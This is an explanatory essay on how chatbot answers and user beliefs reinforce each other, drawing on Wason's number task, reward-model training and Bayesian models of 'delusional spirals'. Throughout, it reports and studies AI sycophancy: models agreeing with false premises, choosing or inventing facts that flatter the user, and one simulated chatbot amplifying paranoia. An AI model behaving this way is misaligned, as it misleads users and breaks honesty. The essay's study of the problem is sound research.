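# How feedback between a user's beliefs and an AI system's answers narrows thinking

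## How a system can confirm a belief without testing it

A belief feedback loop is a cycle in which a user's belief shapes the question, the question shapes the answer, and the answer strengthens the belief. The loop needs a responsive system, such as a chatbot or a search engine, whose output depends on what the user has said. Psychologists were studying how people choose their questions long before chatbots existed, but few sources of information apart from other people used to give answers that changed with the person asking.

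Suppose the owner of a small online shop notices that her website has become slow. She suspects the database, the program that stores her products and orders. Many other things can slow a page, such as oversized images, a script from an advertising company, or an overloaded server, but she has only the database in mind, so she asks a chatbot how to find slow database queries.

The chatbot correctly explains how to turn on the slow-query log and read it, but doesn't address whether the database is the problem, because she did not ask that. She follows the instructions, finds a query that takes half a second, and sees this as support for her suspicion. But almost any busy site would have a query like that, whatever was slowing its pages. Researchers in this field call a finding diagnostic only if it is much more likely under one explanation than under the others, and hers is not. She then asks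 how to speed up that query. Her first question left open the possibility that no query was slow, but now she assumes the database is at fault.

She could have tested her belief at any point by loading a page with the usual images and scripts but no call to the database. If that page had been just as slow, the database was very unlikely to be the main cause.

A person's framing of a problem is what they take the problem to be and which explanations they consider. Tunnel vision is a framing that has narrowed to one explanation when the evidence hasn't ruled out the others. After two questions, the shop owner is well on her way to tunnel vision, even though the chatbot has told her nothing untrue.

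In technical troubleshooting, a system can easily confirm a user's diagnosis without testing it, because several causes can produce the same symptoms. Marozzo and Liò (2026), in *LLM-as-an-Investigator*, warn that a plausible first diagnosis can anchor later reasoning. They argue that a system should treat the user's explanation as one possible cause to investigate, never as evidence for that cause. AI systems do not reliably do this. *MIRAGE-Bench* (2025) tested software agents by giving them plausible but wrong diagnoses of real bugs, written by a language model. One agent adopted the diagnosis and applied a useless fix. Another never repeated the diagnosis but still searched the function it pointed to.

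### Wason's number task

People can fall into the habit of asking only about their own explanation without using a computer. In *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, Wason (1960) gave 29 psychology undergraduates the numbers 2, 4, 6 and told them these fitted a simple rule he had in mind. To discover the rule, each student wrote down more sets of three numbers, with a reason for choosing each set, and Wason said after each one whether it fitted. Students could try as many sets as they liked within the session, and Wason asked them to announce a rule only when they felt highly confident of it.

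The rule was "three numbers in increasing order of magnitude". Six of the 29 students were right the first time they announced a rule. Twenty-two announced a wrong rule, and one never announced a rule.

Suppose a student believes the rule is "numbers rising by two" and tries 8, 10, 12. Wason says yes. The true rule is "rising numbers", so the student would have heard yes under either rule and can't tell from the answer which is right. The same is true of every other set that rises by two. To distinguish the rules, the student needs a set such as 2, 4, 7, which fits the true rule but not the believed one. A "yes" to that set would refute the student's belief. A "no" to 6, 4, 2 would not, because "numbers rising by two" also predicts that answer.

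A typical student in Wason's study, aged 19, tried 8, 10, 12, then 14, 16, 18, then 20, 22, 24, then 1, 3, 5, and announced that each number was two more than the last. Wason counted how many of each student's sets clashed with the reasons the student had written down, and how many agreed. The ratio of clashing to agreeing sets averaged 1.79 among students who were right first time and 0.24 among those who were wrong. Of the 22 students who were wrong, 15 tried no clashing set. The 22 also stopped sooner, after fewer than four sets on average, compared with eight for the successful students.

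Falsification failure means not seeking, or not using, evidence that could show one's hypothesis to be wrong. The 15 students did not seek it, and there are signs that students did not always use it either. After Wason told a student that a rule was wrong, the student's next set still fitted that rule in about half of the cases, though some of those students may have been checking another feature, such as order. Being told "wrong" still helped a good deal, since 10 of the 13 students who announced just one wrong rule got the right one on their next attempt. Wason pointed out that real life has no such authority to judge an inference, and the shop owner does not have one.

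### When a positive test can fail

It is tempting to conclude that people should simply stop looking for cases that fit. Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, showed that this is the wrong lesson. They described what Wason's students did as positive testing: checking a case that should fit if one's hypothesis is true. Such a test can refute a hypothesis or not, depending on how the hypothesis lies in relation to the truth. Take a student who believes "rising by two" and vary the true rule:

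| True rule | Position of "rising by two" | Trying a set that rises by two | Trying a set that does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rising numbers | Wholly inside the truth | Always "yes"; cannot refute | Can refute: 2, 4, 7 gets a "yes" |
| Three even numbers | Overlaps the truth | Can refute: 1, 3, 5 gets a "no" | Can refute: 4, 6, 2 gets a "yes" |
| Consecutive even numbers | Too broad; surrounds the truth | Can refute: 1, 3, 5 gets a "no" | Always "no"; cannot refute |

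In Wason's task, the belief is narrower than the truth, so positive tests cannot expose the mistake. When the belief is broader than the truth, only positive tests can. Klayman and Ha give the example of a manufacturer who believes that television commercials are the way to sell a product. If any visual advertising works, every commercial will succeed, and testing only commercials will never show the manufacturer that magazine advertisements work too. If only prime-time commercials work, the daytime ones will fail and expose the mistake. The manufacturer cannot tell in advance which of these is true.

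Positive testing works best when the thing to explain is rare. Suppose 100 people out of 10,000 have a disease, and a doctor's theory of who gets it picks out 100 people, 50 of them correctly. If the doctor does a positive test, examining someone the theory picks out, there is a 50% chance that the person is healthy and the theory is wrong about them. If the doctor examines someone the theory passes over, the chance of finding a missed patient is 50 in 9,900, or about 0.5%. The positive test is therefore roughly a hundred times more likely to reveal an error. Klayman and Ha prove more generally that when a hypothesis covers about as many cases as the truth does, and both cover less than half of all cases, positive tests are more likely to refute it. The 2-4-6 task doesn't meet the first condition, because the true rule, rising numbers, covers about a sixth of all sets of three numbers, while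 the hypothesis, numbers rising by two, covers only a tiny fraction of those.

Navarro and Perfors (2011), in *Hypothesis generation, sparse categories, and the positive test strategy*, reached a similar result for someone who wants to find the true rule among many but can keep only a few in mind. As in twenty questions, the best question is one whose answer would be "yes" under half of the remaining possibilities. If most hypotheses are sparse, meaning that each covers fewer than half of the possible cases, a case picked at random will probably fit only a minority of them. The likely answer is then "no", which eliminates only that minority. Picking a case that fits the hypotheses one has in mind brings the split closer to even. Positive testing is therefore a sensible default for someone with limited memory when most hypotheses are sparse, and any fault lies in using it in an environment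 that doesn't suit it.

A second mistake is to ask a question that would get much the same answer whether or not the belief is true. Klayman and Ha discuss experiments in which people had to find out whether a stranger was an extrovert. Many chose to ask what the stranger would do to liven up a party, without noticing that introverts and extroverts give much the same answer. Looking for slow queries on a busy website has the same defect.

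### What a responsive system changes

These defences of positive testing assume that the answer depends on the world and not on what the questioner believes. When that is true, people sometimes find evidence against their beliefs without looking for it. Wason's replies, for example, depended only on the numbers, so a student convinced that the rule was "rising by two" who carelessly wrote 2, 4, 7 would have been surprised to learn that it fit. The shop owner will be surprised too if she speeds up her query and the site stays slow.

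A search engine filters existing material by the query, so a slanted search term such as "caffeine health risks" brings up mostly risks. But other people wrote those pages without knowing who would search for them or why, so some will disagree with the searcher. A short list of results also hints that the belief may have little support. Batista and Griffiths (2026), who ran a version of Wason's task with AI agents supplying the number sets, point out in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* that a chatbot generates its material on demand. It never runs out of results, and can write a fluent page on how any part a shop owner names might be slowing down a website.

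Du's *Confirmation Bias in Generative AI Chatbots* (2025) describes how this could build up over a conversation. A language model produces the text most likely to follow what is already there, and text that follows "Why is theory X definitely true?" tends to assume that it is. The reply becomes part of the context for the next one. As the user asks more about the theory, the model becomes less likely to raise a contrary point unless asked. The article is conceptual and reports no measurements, so it does not estimate how often this happens.

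Responsiveness does not have to work this way. Marozzo and Liò built a troubleshooting system that looks for questions whose answers would help distinguish between rival explanations. In their running example, a water pump sometimes fails to start, and the possible causes include a faulty pressure switch and a worn starting capacitor. The system can ask whether the motor hums or stays silent during a failed start. A hum suggests that power is reaching the motor, though it does not prove that the capacitor is at fault. A chatbot could ask the shop owner the same sort of question, but whether it does depends a good deal on its training.

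### Sycophancy and where it comes from

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to give answers that agree with what the user believes or wants, at the expense of accuracy. If the user thinks the database is the bottleneck and it is, a chatbot that agrees is right, not sycophantic. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, therefore count agreement as sycophancy only where the context called for correction, qualification or resistance. The user can convey a belief without stating it, through the framing or tone of a question, as Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) note in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*.

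Uncritical acceptance of the user's framing is the kind of sycophancy that matters most to the feedback loop. Cheng and colleagues designed *ELEPHANT* (2025), a benchmark for advice-giving, to measure this and other behaviours. They found that eight models protected the advice-seeker's self-image far more often than human advisers did. Klem and Peters (2026) applied the benchmark to ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*. The consumer apps were generally more sycophantic than the programming interfaces researchers usually test, with some exceptions, so published figures may understate the sycophancy ordinary users encounter.

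The usual explanation is that chatbots learn to agree with users from human ratings. Late in a chatbot's training, people compare pairs of answers and pick the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices, and further training shifts the chatbot towards answers with a high predicted reward. If raters tend to prefer answers that agree with the person asking, the reward model learns to give extra reward for agreement.

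Shapira and colleagues worked out when training on rewards makes a model agree more often with false beliefs. In their idealised version, training multiplies the original probability of each answer by e^(βr), where r is the reward and β measures how strongly rewards affect the probabilities, then rescales the results to add up to one. For a given question, agreement with a false belief increases exactly when agreeing answers have a higher average weight e^(βr) than correcting ones. Suppose a model agrees with a false premise half of the time, and each agreeing answer earns one unit more reward than each correction. Its rate of agreement rises to 73% with β = 1 and to 88% with β = 2. The rate would hardly change for a model that almost never agreed before this training.

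Measurements suggest that ratings play a smaller role than this might imply. Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined three large collections of human ratings. The preferred answer was more often the more validating one, but only by margins of 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points, and the margin was often largest where the user was right. For invalid moral or interpersonal claims, it reached 23.4 points in one collection but was slightly negative in another. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three open models on three benchmarks at each stage of training. Before any training on preferences, the models already showed at least 92% of the sycophancy they showed after it. Preference training raised the sycophancy score in four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. These models were small, with three to eight billion parameters, and large commercial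 ones may differ. But approval-based training seems to amplify a tendency that models have already largely picked up from ordinary text and from the example answers that developers train them on.

Personal information about the user makes a trained model more likely to agree when it shouldn't. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a matching user profile directly before the question, inappropriate agreement rose by about seven points across 14 models. Many chatbots now store some information about their users.

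### Surer, or out of alternatives

The loop can make a person surer of one explanation or make them stop considering others, and either can happen without the other. The shop owner might become 90% sure that the database is the problem but still keep a list of other suspects, and turn to it when the faster query changes nothing. Or she might stay only moderately sure but have nothing else in mind to check.

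The 19-year-old in Wason's study lost confidence in one rule after another but barely widened the range of rules she was considering. When he told her that "two is added each time" was wrong, she gave that rule up. Her next three announcements were that the middle number is the average of the other two, that the gaps between the numbers are equal, and that one adds the same number each time. All three describe evenly spaced numbers. She found the true rule on her fifth announcement. Wason suspected that early confirmations had "blocked the notion that there might be any alternative" for many of the students, but he measured the rules they announced and the sets of numbers they tried, not the alternatives they had in mind.

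In *Boosting Metacognition in Entangled Human–AI Interaction to Navigate Cognitive–Behavioral Drift*, Lopez-Lopez, Abels and colleagues (2026) conjecture that long use of chatbots leads people to lose sight of some alternatives and ask narrower questions, while growing more confident even without new information. Most experiments so far have tested only the claim about confidence.

The evidence comes from formal models and controlled experiments. The models show what follows from stated assumptions about a user and a system, and the experiments can show that one kind of answer changes what people believe or consider. Records of real conversations show what happens in ordinary use, but they seldom show what the same person would have thought without the chatbot.

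## Formal models of the loop and what they assume

In most formal models of the loop, the user is a Bayesian, someone who revises their confidence by the rules of probability. If the shop owner thinks either the database or oversized images must be slowing her site, and both are equally likely, her odds that it's the database are 1 to 1. New evidence multiplies those odds by its likelihood ratio, which is the probability of seeing the evidence if the database is the cause, divided by the probability of seeing it if the images are. A finding four times as likely under the database explanation raises her odds to 4 to 1, or an 80% probability that the database is the cause. The slow query she found was about as likely either way, so it should hardly have changed her odds.

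Unlike the shop owner, who misjudged what her evidence was worth, the users in these models do the arithmetic correctly. They go wrong only because they are mistaken or unsure about how the chatbot picks what to tell them. Modellers choose such careful reasoners because, if even they can become certain of something false, sloppy or wishful thinking isn't needed to explain false certainty.

### Evidence drawn from the user's own hypothesis

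Batista and Griffiths compare how two kinds of chatbot affect such a user. She has seen some initial data, d₀, and gives each hypothesis h on her list a probability, p(h | d₀). She picks one hypothesis, h*, at random in proportion to those probabilities, and tells it to the chatbot.

An unbiased chatbot ignores h* and draws its data from the process actually at work in the world. After n pieces of data, the user's confidence in each hypothesis is proportional to

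p(h | d₀) × p(d₁ | h) × p(d₂ | h) × … × p(dₙ | h)

As n grows, her starting probabilities matter less, and she becomes more confident in the hypothesis that best predicts the data. If the true hypothesis is on her list, her confidence in it approaches 100%.

A sycophantic chatbot draws its data from p(d | h*), the data one would expect if her hypothesis were true. She takes them for data about the world and updates as before. Averaged over the hypotheses she might name and the data she might then receive, her beliefs don't change at all. To see why, start with her new confidence in h after seeing d₁, which by Bayes' rule is

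p(d₁ | h) p(h | d₀) / Σ p(d₁ | h′) p(h′ | d₀)

where the sum runs over every hypothesis on her list. That sum is the probability she herself gave to seeing d₁. It is also the probability that the chatbot produces d₁, because the chatbot draws from a hypothesis she picked using the same probabilities. Taking the average means multiplying by that probability, so the two sums cancel and leave p(d₁ | h) p(h | d₀). Adding this up over all possible data gives p(h | d₀), her original belief. In other words, the chatbot shows her each kind of evidence exactly as often as she already expected to see it.

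Individual users' beliefs still change, as an example with made-up numbers shows. Suppose 100 shop owners each think there is a 60% chance that the database is to blame and a 40% chance that images are, so about 60 of them name the database and 40 name images. Findings that point to the database turn up 80% of the time when the database is to blame and 20% of the time when images are. The chatbot selects findings as though the cause each owner named were correct, so it gives one that points to the database to 48 of the 60 and 8 of the 40. Those 56 owners become 86% confident in the database and the other 44 drop to 27%, but the average across all 100 is still 60%.

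If the owners keep naming the same hypothesis, about 60 of them end up practically certain that the database is slowing their sites and about 40 that images are, whatever the real cause is. The average belief in the database explanation is still about 60%. A survey that compared average belief before and after would show no change, so researchers looking for this effect have to follow individuals.

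The average stays the same only if the chatbot draws evidence at the rates the hypothesis predicts, including the occasional item that points the other way. If the chatbot gave every owner a finding that agreed with them, the average would rise to about 62% after one round, because the more popular view would gain more than the other lost. Under either rule, though, individual users become more certain without learning anything about the world.

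### A chatbot that chooses which fact to mention

A chatbot can also please people by selecting from real evidence. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, built a model that covers both selection and invention. The question has two possible answers, and their example is whether vaccines are safe or dangerous. The true answer is "safe", and each round of conversation has four steps:

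1. The user states an opinion, picked at random in proportion to her confidence. If she is 70% confident that vaccines are dangerous, she has a 70% chance of saying so.
2. The bot privately draws two facts that bear on the question, such as the day's headlines about a vaccine study and about a child's reaction to a flu shot. Each fact has a 3/5 chance of supporting the true answer and a 2/5 chance of supporting the false one.
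3. The bot reports one fact. When it is impartial, it picks one of the two at random and reports it truthfully. When it is sycophantic, it gives whichever report will most raise the user's confidence in the opinion she just stated, and it may make the report up.
4. The user updates by Bayes' rule, and the next round begins.

In each round, the bot is sycophantic with a fixed probability, called the sycophancy rate, and otherwise impartial. It follows no plan to convince the user of anything and has no access to the true answer. If the user changes her mind, the bot's sycophantic replies support her new opinion.

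A delusional spiral is an extreme form of the loop, in which confidence in a false belief keeps rising over a conversation. Chandra and colleagues counted a spiral as catastrophic if the user became at least 99% confident of the falsehood at any point in 100 rounds. Simulated users started at 50% confidence, and the simulation ran 10,000 conversations at each of 11 sycophancy rates from 0 to 1. Catastrophic spirals were very rare with an impartial bot.

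They then tested two remedies. The first stops the bot from inventing facts, though it can still choose which of the two true ones to mention. The second warns the user that the bot may be sycophantic, whereas a naive user believes it is impartial. A warned user knows exactly how a sycophantic bot operates but not how often this bot is sycophantic, so she estimates that rate and the answer to her question together as the conversation goes on.

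| User | Bot | Catastrophic spirals |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | May invent facts | Rise with the sycophancy rate, to half of all users at a rate of 1 |
| Naive | True facts only | Fewer, but still rise with the rate, and significantly more than with an impartial bot even at 0.1 |
| Warned | May invent facts | Far fewer; significantly more than with an impartial bot at rates from 0.1 to 0.5, then declining from 0.6 |
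| Warned | True facts only | Fewer than for naive users, but rise with the rate; significantly more than with an impartial bot from 0.2 upwards |

A bot that invented facts would mislead people even if it ignored their opinions. To separate this effect from that of sycophancy, Chandra and colleagues also simulated a bot that sometimes made random claims, whatever the user had said. This bot caused some spirals among naive users, but fewer than the sycophantic bot at every rate above zero. The difference comes from the loop, since a random false claim may change what the user says next but does not affect the bot's next answer.

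The third row falls at high rates because a bot that nearly always agrees is easy to spot. The warned user works out that its answers carry little information and stays close to 50%. The bot is harder to detect when it is limited to true facts. With both remedies in place, she was more likely to spiral than with the warning alone, and Chandra and colleagues suspect that selecting true facts leaves fainter statistical traces than inventing false ones. Economists call a similar result Bayesian persuasion, in which a sender can sway a listener who fully understands the sender's strategy.

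*The Sycophancy Externality* (Konigsberg, 2026) makes it easier to judge how much the warning helps, because it reran the model with an inventing bot and 50 rounds per conversation. At a sycophancy rate of 0.8, 44.5% of naive users reached the 99% threshold. Fewer than 0.2% of warned users reached it at any sycophancy rate tested. The warning therefore prevents almost all of the harm in this model, and detecting the rest takes thousands of simulated conversations. Chandra and colleagues reply that even a very small increase matters when a billion people use chatbots. A real warning would also tell people much less than the warned user in the model knows. Chandra and colleagues point out that in two widely reported cases, the users came to suspect flattery and kept spiralling.

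### Why true facts can still mislead

The likelihoods of 3/5 and 2/5 are simple enough that a reader can work out by hand why the first remedy falls short. The calculations in this part use Chandra and colleagues' numbers but do not appear in their paper.

A naive user treats every fact as having a likelihood ratio of 3/5 divided by 2/5, or 1.5, in favour of the answer it supports. If she starts at even odds, one fact for the falsehood moves her to 1.5 to 1, or 60% confidence in it. Eleven more such facts bring her odds to 1.5¹², about 130 to 1, which is just over 99%. Each fact for the truth cancels one for the falsehood, so to pass 99% she needs to hear 12 more facts for the falsehood than for the truth.

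An impartial bot reports a fact for the falsehood 40% of the time. A bot that is always sycophantic but limited to true facts picks whichever of its two facts supports the user's stated belief, if either does. If she states the false belief, the bot can support her unless both facts favour the truth, which happens 3/5 × 3/5, or 36%, of the time, so she hears a fact for the falsehood the other 64%. If she states the true belief, she hears a fact for the falsehood only when both facts favour it, which happens 2/5 × 2/5, or 16%, of the time.

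Because she states each opinion in proportion to her confidence, the chance that the next fact favours the falsehood depends on how much she already believes it. If her confidence in the falsehood is q, the chance is

0.64q + 0.16(1 − q) = 0.16 + 0.48q

At the initial 50% confidence this comes to 40%, the same as with an impartial bot, because the bot's help for her false statements and its help for her true ones balance out. On average, she therefore drifts towards the truth at first. But if a few early facts happen to favour the falsehood, she states it more often and hears more in its favour. The chance reaches 50% when q is about 71%. Above that, she drifts towards the falsehood on average, and by 90% confidence nearly six facts in ten support it, even though every answer the bot gives is true.

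Applying these probabilities to every possible sequence of facts shows that about 15% of users would eventually become 99% sure of the falsehood if they kept talking. With an impartial bot, fewer than 1% would.

The tipping point exists only if the bot is sycophantic often enough. For a bot limited to true facts, the threshold is a rate of about 42%. Below that rate, users drift towards the truth on average, however confident they are, but some still pass 99% confidence by chance, which is why spirals increased even at a rate of 10%. Above it, users tend to end up near one of two extremes. *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* (2026) describes the same pattern with continuous equations for a user's misinterpretation of a subject. Once feedback from the assistant passes a critical strength, it amplifies the user's initial leaning, and the equations have two stable states, one of which represents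 a delusional belief.

It isn't clear whether the rate for real chatbots is above or below 42%. Chandra and colleagues give an order-of-magnitude estimate of 50–70%, based on a benchmark by Fanous and colleagues. According to Batista and Griffiths, that benchmark found sycophantic behaviour in 58.2% of cases, but only 14.7% of cases involved a model changing a correct answer to an incorrect one after the user disagreed. Giving way to an objection also differs from choosing which true facts to mention. The simulation figures show how the mechanism behaves, but they can't be used to estimate how many people will spiral.

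### Language models in both roles

Equations leave out most of what happens in a conversation, including tone, emotion and the content of what people say. *Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2026) gives a broader account of how vulnerable people come to harm, through a process it calls bidirectional belief amplification. The title borrows the psychiatric term for two people who share and reinforce one delusion. The user tends to favour information that fits existing beliefs and to reason towards comforting conclusions. Because the chatbot agrees too readily and adapts to whatever is already in the conversation, a suspicion can grow in both the user's thinking and the chatbot's replies. The user may also come to see the chatbot as a companion, which makes its replies harder to doubt, and withdraw from people who might have disagreed.

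To show that the amplification could occur, they had the language model GPT-4o-mini play both sides. One copy played a user with a given level of paranoia, who opened by worrying that colleagues had deliberately left them out of a lunch. A second copy played a chatbot with one of six characters, ranging from one that reinforced paranoia to one that asked questions. Each pair talked for ten turns, and a third copy rated the paranoia in every message from 1 to 10. Across the 300 conversations, more paranoia in a chatbot message predicted more in the user's next message (regression coefficient 0.374), and more in a user message predicted more in the chatbot's next message (0.450). Both estimates control for the pairing, the point in the conversation, and each side's own earlier level of paranoia.

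Each side therefore followed the other, as a feedback loop requires, but the same coefficients would let a calm chatbot calm a worried user. The researchers had also instructed some of the chatbots to reinforce paranoia, so the results can't show how often an ordinary chatbot would do so. The biggest limitation is that a language model played the user, and it may pick up its partner's mood much more readily than a person would. Dohnány and colleagues acknowledge that simulated users reveal little about human thinking. They consider the chatbot's adaptation to expressed paranoia firmer evidence, but say they don't know how common such amplification is among real users.

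### Changing the assumptions

In both Bayesian models, the user chooses which opinion to state at random, with probability proportional to her confidence in it. A real person would more likely state the opinion she thinks is most probable. If the user in the worked example did that, the fully sycophantic bot would support the falsehood 64% of the time as soon as her confidence in it passed 50%, and the tipping point would drop from 71% to 50%. A real user could also ask a neutral question, giving the bot no opinion to agree with.

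These models also assume that the user hears only from the chatbot. If, for each answer from the truthful but fully sycophantic bot, she also finds one impartial fact elsewhere and gives it equal weight, the tipping point rises from 71% to about 92%. With two outside facts per answer, the tipping point disappears, and she drifts towards the truth on average at any level of confidence. Even a little independent evidence therefore changes the result considerably, as long as she keeps treating it as evidence.

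Outside evidence loses this power if people count their own opinions twice. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) models many users and one AI system that learns from all of them. Each user repeatedly measures an unknown quantity in the world, with random errors, and combines the measurements with the AI's report. The AI builds this report from the users' beliefs, so it already contains their earlier opinions, but they treat it as an independent source.

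The outcome depends on the product of three numbers: the number of users, the AI's trust in each user, and each user's trust in the AI. A trust of 0.1 means taking the other side's stated certainty at a tenth of its face value. If the product is below 1, everyone converges on the truth. If it is above 1, the group becomes certain of a false value, as it did in all 15 simulated runs at 1.1. In that case, early errors come to outweigh everything learned later, because new measurements add evidence at a steady pace while double counting multiplies the weight of old opinions every round.

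With 100 users, a trust of just over 0.1 on each side is enough to meet the condition. With only one user, the two trust values must multiply to more than 1, so at least one of them, the user or the AI, has to trust the other more than itself. The danger Qiu and colleagues describe therefore applies mainly to whole populations whose opinions feed back into a shared system. They add that people tend to give each opinion less weight as the group gets larger, so the condition doesn't automatically hold for a system with millions of users.

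Other people can be a source of correction too. Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti (2026), in *Teacher Knows It Best*, object that models of delusional spirals leave other people out. They place chatbot users in a social network where each person's belief is also pulled towards those of their neighbours. In their simulations, neighbours alone did not move the network out of the delusional state, because they were under the same influence. The network escaped when the researchers turned a few of the best-connected people into "teachers", who move towards the truth at a constant speed and ignore everyone else. But the model assumes that the teachers learn the truth. It can show how far their influence would spread, but not whether someone deep in a spiral would still listen to them. Withdrawal from friends is among the symptoms that Chandra and colleagues mention but do not model.

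Users can also influence other people. Konigsberg added a second person who talks to the user for ten rounds after the chatbot conversation and assumes the user is an ordinary honest source. When a naive user had talked to a fully sycophantic bot, this listener ended up, on average, 11.4 percentage points less confident of the truth than when the bot had been impartial. Warned users caused 85 to 95% as large a loss as naive users did, and Konigsberg concludes that warnings protect users but not the people they talk to.

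The comparison with an impartial bot makes this effect look worse than it is, because much of what Konigsberg measures as bias passed on by warned users may simply be knowledge they never gained. A warned user who spots a sycophantic bot stays near 50% because she has learned almost nothing from it. Her listener then learns little from her, and ends up less sure of the truth than a listener whose friend had talked to an impartial bot.

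The user in the Chandra model always completes 100 rounds, but a real user can stop at any time. After five agreeable answers and no disagreeable ones, she would be 88% confident, and might well stop there and act on her belief. Wason's students who announced a wrong rule had stopped testing sooner than the successful ones. Stopping early would prevent the most extreme confidence, but it would also end the chance of meeting contrary evidence in the conversation. People who enjoy being agreed with may stay longest, and none of the simulations described above allow for that.

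In a model by Gallacher, which Ghosh and colleagues summarise, the chatbot also changes, growing more sycophantic as the user's satisfaction rises, and spirals develop faster. The fixed rate of sycophancy in the Chandra model may therefore understate how quickly a system that learns from approval could draw a user into a spiral.

Chandra and colleagues regard their ideal reasoner as the best case, and argue that if she is vulnerable, ordinary people will be too. They are right that good reasoning is not a complete defence, but it doesn't follow that real people would spiral more often than the simulated ones. The naive user reasons perfectly from the false premise that the bot is impartial, and gives every answer its full weight. Someone who only half listens to a chatbot, or discounts what machines tell them, reasons less well than the ideal user but is safer, because they would need far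 more than 12 net validations to reach 99%.

### A fixed list of explanations

All of these Bayesian users start with a fixed list of possible answers. Bayes' rule shifts probability among the answers on that list but can't add a new one. If an advertising script is slowing the shop owner's site and she has thought only of the database and the images, no finding can raise the script's probability, because she never assigned it one.

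This also limits what an unbiased chatbot can do for her. The proof that data from the true process lead her to the truth assumes that the truth is among the explanations she considers. When it isn't, the same mathematics makes her increasingly sure of whichever of those explanations predicts the data best. She could see only representative evidence and still end up certain that the images are to blame. A real person might notice that neither explanation fits well and look for a third, but the model has no such step.

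In the vaccine example, the two hypotheses cover every possibility, since vaccines either are safe or are not. But with only two hypotheses, growing surer of one means growing less sure of the other, and the model cannot separately represent forgetting that the other exists. Calling the options "the database" and "something else" would not solve this, because a shop owner who gives "something else" a 30% chance might have four specific alternatives in mind or none.

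The simulations with language models use free text, so new explanations could appear in them or drop out, but the researchers did not measure this. Dohnány and colleagues rated paranoia on a single scale, on which a user who has stopped considering innocent reasons for the missed lunch can score the same as one who is very worried but still has them in mind. Qiu and colleagues had 100 simulated people repeatedly consult an AI authority that summarised the group's views, and found that their opinions converged. This result concerns how much people differ from one another, and a group can come to agree while each member still knows the alternatives.

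Batista and Griffiths write that when a user's beliefs are already grounded in reality, a sycophantic chatbot "simply narrows their view". In their equations, this narrowing is a shift of probability towards one hypothesis. The other hypotheses become less probable, but none is dropped. A model of tunnel vision would also need to specify how hypotheses come to mind and drop out of consideration, and how the chatbot's answers affect this. Navarro and Perfors modelled part of this process with a reasoner who can keep only a few hypotheses in mind, but that reasoner gets answers from the world, not from a system that adapts to the question.

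## How the loop differs from persuasion

Persuasion moves a person towards a position that the source holds or has been assigned. The sycophantic bot in Chandra and colleagues' model has no position of its own on vaccines and backs whatever the user has just said.

Suppose the shop owner thinks the database is slowing her site, her business partner thinks oversized images are, and they consult a chatbot separately. If a hosting company that sells faster databases had set up the chatbot to name the database as the cause, the owner would become surer of her explanation and the partner less sure of his, so their views would move closer together. A chatbot that works within whatever explanation the user gives it would instead make each of them surer of their own and push their views further apart, even if nobody wanted them to believe anything in particular.

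Persuasion moves people who started apart toward the system's position, so they converge, while the loop moves each person further toward what they already believed, so they diverge. A persuasive system also keeps its position throughout the conversation, while a system in the loop shifts with the user. If the owner began to suspect the images halfway through, the hosting company's chatbot would keep blaming the database, but the agreeable one would start blaming the images.

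### A judge who knows the strategy

Persuasion can work without lies, even on a listener who knows what the persuader is doing. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) gives the example of a prosecutor who wants convictions and a judge who wants to be right. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The judge convicts when guilt is at least as likely as innocence, so without evidence she would acquit everyone. If every investigation revealed the truth, she would convict 30%.

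The prosecutor chooses which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to order, among other parts of the investigation, and must by law report the full result. If 30 out of 100 defendants are guilty, his best choice is an investigation that incriminates all 30 of them and 30 of the 70 innocent. The judge knows how he designed it, so she works out that a defendant with an incriminating result has a 50% chance of being guilty. That is just enough for her to convict, so she convicts 60 people, half of them innocent. She acquits the other 40 and is certain that they are innocent.

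Her average belief is still 30%, with sixty defendants at 50% and forty at 0%. Bayes' rule guarantees that the average stays the same however the prosecutor designs the investigation. He gains because her verdict depends only on whether her belief reaches a threshold. She convicts at 50% just as she would at 100%, and he loses nothing when her belief drops to 0%, since she would have acquitted those defendants anyway.

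The loop can also work by selection, as with the bot that reports only true facts but chooses which ones. It differs from the prosecutor's case because the listener's beliefs set the bot's target. The prosecutor wants a conviction whatever the judge thinks, and if she already leaned towards guilt, he would have no reason to show her anything. If he behaved like a sycophantic chatbot, he would look for signs of guilt when she was inclined to convict and signs of innocence when she was inclined to acquit. Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor also can't hide a result once he has it, whereas the bot sees two facts and leaves one out.

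### When a chatbot argues against the user

Researchers can test the prediction that the system's position will shift with the user's by telling a chatbot to disagree. In *Beyond One-Way Influence*, Jiang, Guo and colleagues gave each of 266 people in the United States one of 50 controversial topics, such as whether high schools should require community service. Two groups debated their topics for at least ten minutes with the language model GPT-4o, which was instructed to take the opposite side. For one group, the instructions also included the participant's background, general opinions and written argument. A control group read a statement opposing their view and could search the web.

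Participants rated their agreement before and after, and the researchers had the model give its own rating at the end of each conversation. The average results, on a five-point scale, were:

| | Control | Standard chatbot | Personalized chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in the person's opinion | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| Change in the chatbot's stance | 0 | 1.19 | 1.48 |
| Gap between them, before and after | not given | 3.46 to 1.71 | 3.54 to 1.65 |

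Neither chatbot changed people's opinions detectably more than the control condition did. The chatbots' own positions moved by more than a point, towards neutral but not, on average, over to the participant's side. In 133 of the 166 conversations, the chatbot and the participant finished closer together without swapping sides, and in 89 of those the chatbot had moved more.

People and chatbots both shifted more with personalization, but the evidence that personalization caused this is weak. Neither chatbot's effect on people was distinguishable from zero. The personalized chatbot itself shifted 0.29 points more than the other one, but that difference is only about 1.7 times its standard error, so it could also be chance.

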